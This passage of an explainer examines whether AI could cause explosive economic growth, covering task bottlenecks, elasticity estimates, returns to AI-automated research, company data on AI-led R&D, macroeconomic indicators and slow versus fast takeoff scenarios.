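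A lack of capable robots may limit growth the most. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, and much of the rest goes to people who build, repair, carry or care for things. If AI could do all office work but had no capable robots to control, this other half would soon limit growth. Better software might speed up the design of robots, but someone would still have to build and test them. GATE assumes that more computing lets AI do manual tasks just as it does other tasks, so its growth rates are too high if good robots arrive much later than good software.

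### Work that customers want from a person

A robot that could rewire an old house would remove that bottleneck. People might keep other work even if machines could do it, because customers prefer a person. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank FAI, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned about $17.47 an hour plus tips in 2023, compared with an average wage of $2–3 in India. They earn more because their customers are richer, not because they are far more productive.

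Imas calls work like this the relational sector. Research can't easily remove this kind of bottleneck, because the human is part of what the customer is buying.

A preference for human service could stop growth fairly early or leave room for a very long boom, depending on how much of this work there is and who can do it. Suppose people insist on a human for tasks that make up 5 percent of costs today, and AI does everything else for free. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output could rise 72-fold if everyone moved into those jobs, which would take more than 15 years at 30 percent growth a year. If nobody moved, output could reach at most 3.6 times today's level, which would take about five years at the same rate.

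Tastes may also change. Many people who once wanted a bank clerk or a travel agent now use a website. The barista example shows that some demand for human service remains after automation, but not how large that demand would be if everyone were several times richer.

### What is known about the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI can do and the ones it can't. Both models instead rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital in general.

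| Study | Elasticity between capital and labour | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and others, a review of many estimates | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Knoblach and others | 0.45–0.87 | GATE |

All of these estimates are below one, so weak links are probably real. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can hand whole tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. This is a good reason to think GATE's 0.61 is too high, but it doesn't establish that the right value is 0.3.

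The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests an elasticity below one, but not a precise value. The share rose in the 1990s, while computers were spreading to new uses, and a given fall in price could raise or lower the share depending on how many new uses appear.

Software development offers a rough check. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of lines of code about 17-fold but releases only 1.3-fold. The two-task formula fits these figures with an elasticity of about 0.3 if writing code was half the cost of making software, and about 0.4 if it was 30 percent. This is weak evidence about the whole economy because it covers only one occupation, and many of the extra lines may be worthless.

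Past estimates of how easily machines replace workers may also stop applying, because they are based on machines that needed people to run them. AI that could do most of a job might replace workers more easily. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks people will still have to decide which hypothesis to test even when computers do all the calculations. If AI starts making those decisions well, that weak link would also disappear.

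Better data could narrow the range. When the price of a task falls by 90 percent, spending on it relative to other tasks should fall by about 80 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, fall by about 60 percent if it is 0.61, and rise if it is above one. Researchers would need to follow the same tasks over time. The rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue can't settle the question, because total spending on AI also rises when people find new uses for it. Records of where displaced workers go would help as much, since in the calculation for 30 percent of tasks, letting workers move raises growth about as much as doubling the elasticity does.

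## Whether AI research done by AI would speed itself up

Jones and Tonetti estimate that an unlimited free supply of software would raise US output by less than 1 percent. But some software improves AI itself. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, each new system could help build the next one sooner, and the eventual effect on output could be far larger than we would infer from programmers' pay. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

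Better AI increases the amount of research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. AI developers can't repeat the gains they got from removing duplicated text from their training data, for example, or from working out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing. Progress speeds up only if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

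### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The company takes 12 months to double its software's efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers it can run. If the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in about 8.5 months. If it requires four times as much work, it takes 24 months.

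| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 1.4 times the work of the last | Each takes 4 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

Economists summarise this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. In the table, r is 2 when each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, and 0.5 when it takes four times as much. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

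The usual equation comes from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord (2026) discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The more researchers duplicate each other's work, the further λ falls below 1. The faster new ideas get harder to find, the larger β is. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and

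growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r, or λ divided by β, being larger than 1. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with efficiency in place of GDP and λ − β in place of b. The table assumes no duplication, so λ is 1, and it sets β to 0.5 or 2.

With r at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. Ord argues that the time each cycle takes would end the acceleration before then. By the tenth doubling, the company would have only about 16 days to find improvements, build a new system and test it. If that always took at least three months, and each system were twice as efficient as the last, growth would settle at 16-fold a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new system brought a larger improvement than the last. But Ord shows that efficiency can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless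 the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which puts r at 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues.

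| Estimate | Type of software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and a value just above 1 would bring very little acceleration. If r were 1.07, each doubling in the example would take about 4 percent less time than the last, and the pace of progress would take about 11 years to double.

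Tadepalli's estimate treats staff as the only research input. If computing for experiments also contributed to past progress and grew faster than staff did, the true value of r would be lower.

Efficiency may not be enough either. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and argues that AI must also keep learning to do new kinds of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold progress back.

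Tadepalli estimates how fast this is happening from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 50 percent of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This is more than three times as fast as the second condition requires, but the uncertainty is large, and METR's 96 tasks may not resemble the work of an AI company.

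Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did nearly all the research. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth.

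### Research fields that help one another

Even if AI software can't speed up its own progress alone, it might with help from other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software could help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI researchers, who could improve the software further. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

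Some made-up numbers show how the loops combine. Suppose that doubling the amount of AI research improves software enough to produce 0.7 of another doubling. Better chips add 0.2, and extra income spent on computers adds another 0.2.

| Source of additional AI research | Doublings from one doubling of AI research |
|---|---|
| Better software | 0.7 |
| Better chips | 0.2 |
| More spending on computers | 0.2 |
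| Total | 1.1 |

Progress accelerates because the two loops together total 1.1, which is above 1. Neither is enough alone, since the technological loop contributes 0.9 and the economic loop 0.2. If chips and spending contributed only 0.1 each, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down.

The paper's general condition follows the same logic. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas. Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, whether or not growth reaches 30 percent a year.

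They also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

The simulation is good evidence that a small amount of automation outside software could be enough. It is much weaker evidence about when growth would speed up, because it assumes that AI has fully automated software research, which no company has reported doing. Ord points out that the model also measures AI's progress only by its efficiency. If AI also became more intelligent, the explosion could be faster.

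Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet outside software. Jones and Tonetti found that automation has historically taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Someone who expects that pace to continue can accept the model's mathematics and still expect ordinary growth.

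### Computing for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company that doubles its number of AI researchers without buying chips has no more computing power for experiments than before.

Under the two-task formula, if thinking and experiments each make up half the cost of research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the speed of research. The loop would then eventually stop accelerating research, even with r above 1, because each additional AI researcher would add less useful research than the last. Tadepalli's simulations leave out this problem and the computing needed to train new models.

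Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. AI seems to be getting better at this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. But the test covered only difficult points, so it doesn't show how much computing power Claude's choices would save over a whole project.

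More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This helps less if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, because developers then have to test them on larger and larger models.

The evidence doesn't settle how serious the shortage would be. Tadepalli cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing that range from zero, where extra researchers are useless without extra computing, to well above one. The company could also buy more chips, but progress would then depend on how fast chip factories can expand as well as on better software.

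### How many researchers can work at once

Standard models assume that adding researchers speeds up progress no matter how many there already are. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 10, and a million times as many speed it up by a factor of 1,000.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks it is implausible that adding researchers could speed up research without limit. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. Some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

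Two research teams can also waste effort by making the same discovery, because two copies of a design are worth no more than one. This differs from manufacturing, where two factories that make the same robot produce twice as many robots as one.

Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on technology too. An accurate simulator would let the robot engineers test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents could let more of them work on one project. How research progresses after AI automates it then depends on how fast such tools improve.

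| Growth in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once | Result, if progress would otherwise explode |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of AI researchers | The explosion is as fast as in standard models |
| Slower than the supply of AI researchers, but faster than the technology they are improving | The explosion is slower |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

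Past data don't show which row applies. The estimates of r come from years when research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, but automation could multiply the number of researchers by thousands. For software to speed up its own progress, r would still have to be above 1, but that would no longer be enough.

Trammell also gives several reasons why AI might avoid the problem. AI researchers can share code and notes instantly, and new ones don't need years of training, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Each AI researcher could also become more capable. Copies of the same model currently tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of having many, but developers may eventually build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

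He concludes that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, so his objection is mainly about timing. He suggests measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

### Bottlenecks within a research field

Research consists of many tasks, and speeding up some of them may achieve little if the others take as long as before. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models research in any field, from cancer drugs to software, with machines doing some tasks and people doing the rest. In his model, how much AI speeds up research depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks hold back the work.

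His main example uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, with a third of the research budget going to equipment and materials and two thirds to people. When some tasks become free, the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (share of the old budget that went to the remaining tasks)²

If everything that machines already do became free, people's tasks, which take two thirds of the budget, would remain, and research would be at most 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast. But AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator. If it could improve only half of the spending on equipment and materials, five sixths of the budget would remain, and the limit would be 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

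The table applies the formula to cases where AI also takes over human tasks.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up if all equipment and materials become free | Largest speed-up if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | no limit | 36 times |

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Even if AI does its tasks infinitely well, a tenfold speed-up isn't possible until it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Once AI does most of the human work, the equipment matters just as much.

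Jones gives two kinds of evidence that bottlenecks are this strong. In earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, he compared research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the typical field. That study looked at differences in the people on a team, not in the machines they used, so it may be a poor guide to AI. He also points out that computers do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. The example is persuasive for a tool that does one task, but AI could take over many, including some that held research back after calculation became fast.

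AI research is probably one of the easier fields to speed up. Jones expects that a superintelligence could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might bring only a modest gain in drug development. AI research lies somewhere in between because its experiments need computing. If that computing played the role of the equipment AI can't improve, and took up a sixth of the budget, progress could still become 36 times as fast. But this would be a one-time increase in speed unless something also relieved the shortage of computing.

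### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI does. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 percent in February.

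IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

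These figures are good evidence that Claude's role grew quickly, though the evidence would be stronger if someone other than Claude had done the rating. They don't measure how much faster research became. If the tasks that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. Anthropic weights each category by the time staff spend on it. This may understate Claude's role, because a task that AI does almost alone takes little staff time.

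In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's evaluators had extensive access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it.

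Faster progress at Anthropic could also come from the method used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced these models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefits of the same method later. If AI were doing the research, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time.

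Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but finds no acceleration in one of its four measures. Agents could do little AI research in 2024, when this acceleration began, so progress can speed up sharply without their help.

OpenAI's data look more dramatic. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on its own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the logarithmic measure OpenAI uses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

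This is evidence that OpenAI suddenly got much better at one stage of training, but not that AI was responsible. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on an online forum, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing all at once. If so, the fall in loss was mostly a delayed gain and should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If loss kept falling at the same pace for another year or two, this explanation would become much less convincing.

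Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A change in loss can therefore be a poor guide to the change in capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that two broader capability indices show no break in trend.

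Together, the company data make it likely that AI now speeds up AI research somewhat, but none of them measures r, the returns to research. A company could double its research speed with AI tools and then stay at that speed. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much more progress came from a given increase in AI research, with computing and human staff held constant.

### From faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

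AI research could become several times faster with little immediate effect on GDP. A better model adds to output only once people use it to produce more, and a company may keep its best models for its own research. GDP could rise much later than measures of AI progress if other work limited production.

Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" between research and the economy. Slow tasks limit progress within each research field, and slow fields limit productivity across the economy. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would therefore not bring tenfold growth unless research also sped up in most other fields the economy depends on.

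Suppose productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year everywhere, and AI raises this to 10 percent in sectors that make up a fifth of the economy. Overall productivity growth at first rises to 2.8 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1). But if the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of products is 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their income on what the fast sectors make.

| Years after the speed-up | Fast sectors' share of spending | Overall productivity growth |
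|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 6% | 1.6% |

Growth would keep rising only if AI sped up research in other sectors faster than this effect reduced the contribution of the first sectors. This can happen in Davidson and colleagues' model because progress in one field helps research in the others. Progress in robotics, energy and construction would probably matter most, since AI software can do little physical work without it, but research in those fields needs more equipment and physical testing than AI research does.

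Jones thinks a much smaller acceleration is more feasible and would still matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without the increase.

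## What evidence would show that a transition has begun

By itself, AI's share of GDP is a weak signal of whether growth is about to speed up, because it depends on AI's price as well as on how much AI people use.

Suppose AI starts at 0.8 percent of nominal GDP, roughly Korinek and McKelvey's figure for 2025. Suppose also that it keeps growing by 145 percent a year, as they estimate it did in 2024 and 2025, while the rest of the economy grows by 4 percent a year.

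| Year | AI's share of GDP | Growth of total nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | |
| 1 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 17.4% |

AI grows from a negligible share of the economy to a fifth of it in four years, and total growth looks fairly ordinary for the first two.

Now suppose that each year the price of AI falls 16-fold and people use about 17 times as much of it. Spending on AI then grows by 4 percent a year, as fast as the rest of the economy, and its share of GDP stays at 0.8 percent. After four years the economy produces nearly 77,000 times as much AI as at the start. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth", in which a country exports far more but gains nothing because the price of its exports collapses.

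Neither case is a forecast. The first case would probably need more computing capacity than companies plan to build. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper estimating that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will double to $755 billion in 2026 but rise only 44 percent in 2027. The second case assumes that people spend hardly any more on AI however good it gets, although the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about fivefold in the past year.

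### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus proposed looking at several statistics together. He defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, a lower threshold than the usual 30 percent for explosive growth. The results below are from the 2017 draft, which uses data up to 2014 or 2015, rather than the version published in a journal in 2021.

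The tests come from a standard growth model:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income. Effective capital is capital adjusted for quality, so a machine that does twice as much work counts as two machines. If effective capital grows by 15 percent a year and the workforce stays the same size, output grows by 6 percent a year when α is 40 percent and by 12 percent when α is 80 percent.

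Improvements in machines raise α if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and lower it if the elasticity is below one.

Nordhaus simulates an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, and becomes enormous after about 70 years. Wages also rise, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers receive a tiny share of income. A transition could therefore happen without wages falling.

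| Test | What the data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
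| Information capital (computers, software and similar assets) rising as a share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden gains from information technology appearing as productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line to estimate how far away a singularity might be. If they continued that way, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital.

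These dates are much less reliable than the verdicts. In the model, effective capital per worker has to rise about 7,800-fold to take capital's share from 40 to 80 percent if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. If effective capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, that takes 64 years in the first case and 26 in the second. AI that could replace workers more easily than earlier machines did would raise the elasticity and make the old trend a poor guide.

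One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, makes the related objection that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions, but still accepts the results as evidence against a singularity soon. That seems right for 2015, when the tests could detect a transition already under way but could provide little evidence about technology that didn't exist yet.

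Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share rose while its prices fell. A rising share for AI would therefore fit the pattern of earlier computing products, which did not bring explosive growth.

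### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of Nordhaus's tests every month and adds several others. It leaves out the elasticity and the hidden gains because they are hard to measure regularly. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could either rise or fall. The ratio might rise if companies built up a lot of capital before it produced much, but it would fall if each machine later produced more every year, because output would then grow faster than capital.

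For each of its 12 indicators, the lab estimates the normal ups and downs from data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how the series might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transition, and one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence. The lab's ratings for July 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
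|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share across supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

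If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would probably rate as mild or strong by chance. Six do, but several of them overlap. The comparison with 2010 also means that a series can rate highly just by continuing a rise that began decades ago, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both of its strong indicators this way. The growth rates are better evidence, and none of them has clearly broken from its past behaviour. In the lab's June edition, Trammell writes that the macroeconomic data still contain little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

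The supply-chain measures matter because growth could become very fast if machines built more machines without human workers. Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000. It pays its workers $100, keeps $100 as the return on its capital and spends $800 on parts. If half of that $800 eventually goes to workers at its suppliers and half to capital, capital's total share of the price is 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that no one had to be paid to work at any stage of production. In electronics, capital's total share is flat or falling slightly.

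Official figures have looked stronger since July, and output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter. At nonfinancial corporations, output per hour was 5.0 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS, about twice the increase for nonfarm business as a whole. This is the most striking official figure suggesting a change, but it covers only part of the economy and is preliminary.

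A similar surge a year earlier didn't last. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. Quartz (2026) reported that the rate had fallen to 0.3 percent by the first quarter of 2026. The bureau now calls the latest rate, 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, so it must have revised the 5.2 percent figure down.

Labour's share of the value of nonfarm business output also fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But tariffs can lower this figure without any automation. Suppose businesses sell output worth $100, of which $53 goes to workers, $40 to owners and $7 to the government in sales taxes and customs duties. If new tariffs raise both the price of that output and government revenue by $1, labour's measured share falls from 53 to 52.5 percent, but workers still receive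 57 percent of the $93 that goes to workers and owners.

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, makes this correction and finds no fall in labour's share from the launch of ChatGPT to the first quarter of 2026. Prakken's measure had already fallen from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, so even a real decline now could have causes older than language models. The correction doesn't cover the latest two quarters, but in the third quarter productivity rose much faster than hourly pay, which would lower labour's share in any strong quarter.

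Investment has changed more than any other series, with spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP. This spending raises the share of information capital, which Nordhaus would count as a positive sign. But it mostly reflects what companies expect to earn, and they could be wrong. In April, *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) argued that AI was in the last stage of a bubble, that a price war was building, and that productivity gains would disappoint. Chip rental prices since then are hard to reconcile with a price war.

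### When AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that AI's price could show that a transition has begun. New models now compete mainly with older ones, so the price of a given quality of AI falls quickly. Once AI can do a worker's job, buyers will compare its price with a wage. The price may then fall more slowly or even rise, and GDP growth could pick up abruptly, because AI capacity is already growing fast but falling prices keep that growth from showing up in GDP.

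Suppose an AI agent uses $2 of computing to do bookkeeping that would take a person an hour and cost $40. Competition keeps the price of that work near $2 if computing is plentiful, but if computing is scarce, employers will outbid one another and the price could rise to almost $40. A transition would therefore raise the price only if computing were scarce. If companies built computing fast enough, AI could replace a great many bookkeepers while the price of its work kept falling.

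There are signs that AI chips are scarce in 2026. The TMTPost news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for renting Nvidia's AI chips by up to 21% on 1 October.

| Chip | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
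| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Older chips usually get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so an increase in the H100's rental price is unusual. But Nebius also raised the price of ordinary processors by 25 percent and of their memory by about 41 percent. These increases suggest higher costs or a general shortage at least as much as they suggest that AI is competing with workers.

Nebius's prices are not typical either. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74.

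Higher chip rents also don't necessarily make AI services more expensive. If rents rise 20 percent but better software halves the computing needed for a task, the task costs 40 percent less to run. The evidence on service prices is mixed. Zhu's main index stopped falling in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter.

Korinek and McKelvey's price data end in 2025, so they don't show whether the rapid fall has slowed. A better test would be to track the price of a finished piece of work, such as a month's bookkeeping for a small shop, and compare it with what people charge for the same work. If the price stopped falling even though chips were plentiful and several companies offered the service, competition with wages would be a more likely explanation than a shortage.

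### Would output double in four years before it doubled in one?

GDP might give years of warning before explosive growth, or almost none. AI Impacts describes a way to distinguish these cases, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has experienced.

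Christiano expects weaker versions of a powerful technology to arrive first and already be useful, so GDP should rise before the most capable AI exists. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues, however, that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on GDP until just before it transforms the economy.

In a reply to the post, Christiano considers the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. In the year after it equals human output, the total rises from 2 to 4 times human output, its first doubling within a year. Four years before AI output equaled human output, it was about 1 percent of human output, so the total had already roughly doubled over those four years. Tripling is therefore close to the boundary between the two kinds of takeoff.

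The table extends the example to other speeds. It leaves out ordinary growth in human output, which would add a few percentage points a year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | Growth four years before the first one-year doubling | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Total increase over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 8% | 19% | 39% | 69% | 3.0 times |
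| 3 | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 1.1 times |

If AI output grows fivefold a year, GDP growth looks normal until about two years before GDP doubles within a single year. By the time statisticians have published and revised the figures, only a year might be left.

Present growth rates fall on both sides of the boundary. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 145 percent corresponds to the first row, and the growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales corresponds to the third. Neither measures AI that fully replaces people, because most customers still use AI as a tool. Christiano expects some measures of output to show a slow takeoff and others a fast one, depending on how much value they assign to AI research.

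The takeoff could also be slower because people and AI work together. If AI raises workers' output long before it can replace them, GDP starts to rise earlier than in the table. One source of this effect is that AI can handle short tasks before long ones, and Christiano thinks there may be a 30 percent chance that this alone makes the takeoff clearly slow. Another participant thinks the effect is negligible, because the steps left to people would hold back the whole process. On that view, the bottlenecks that keep growth low today would also make it rise more suddenly once AI removed them.

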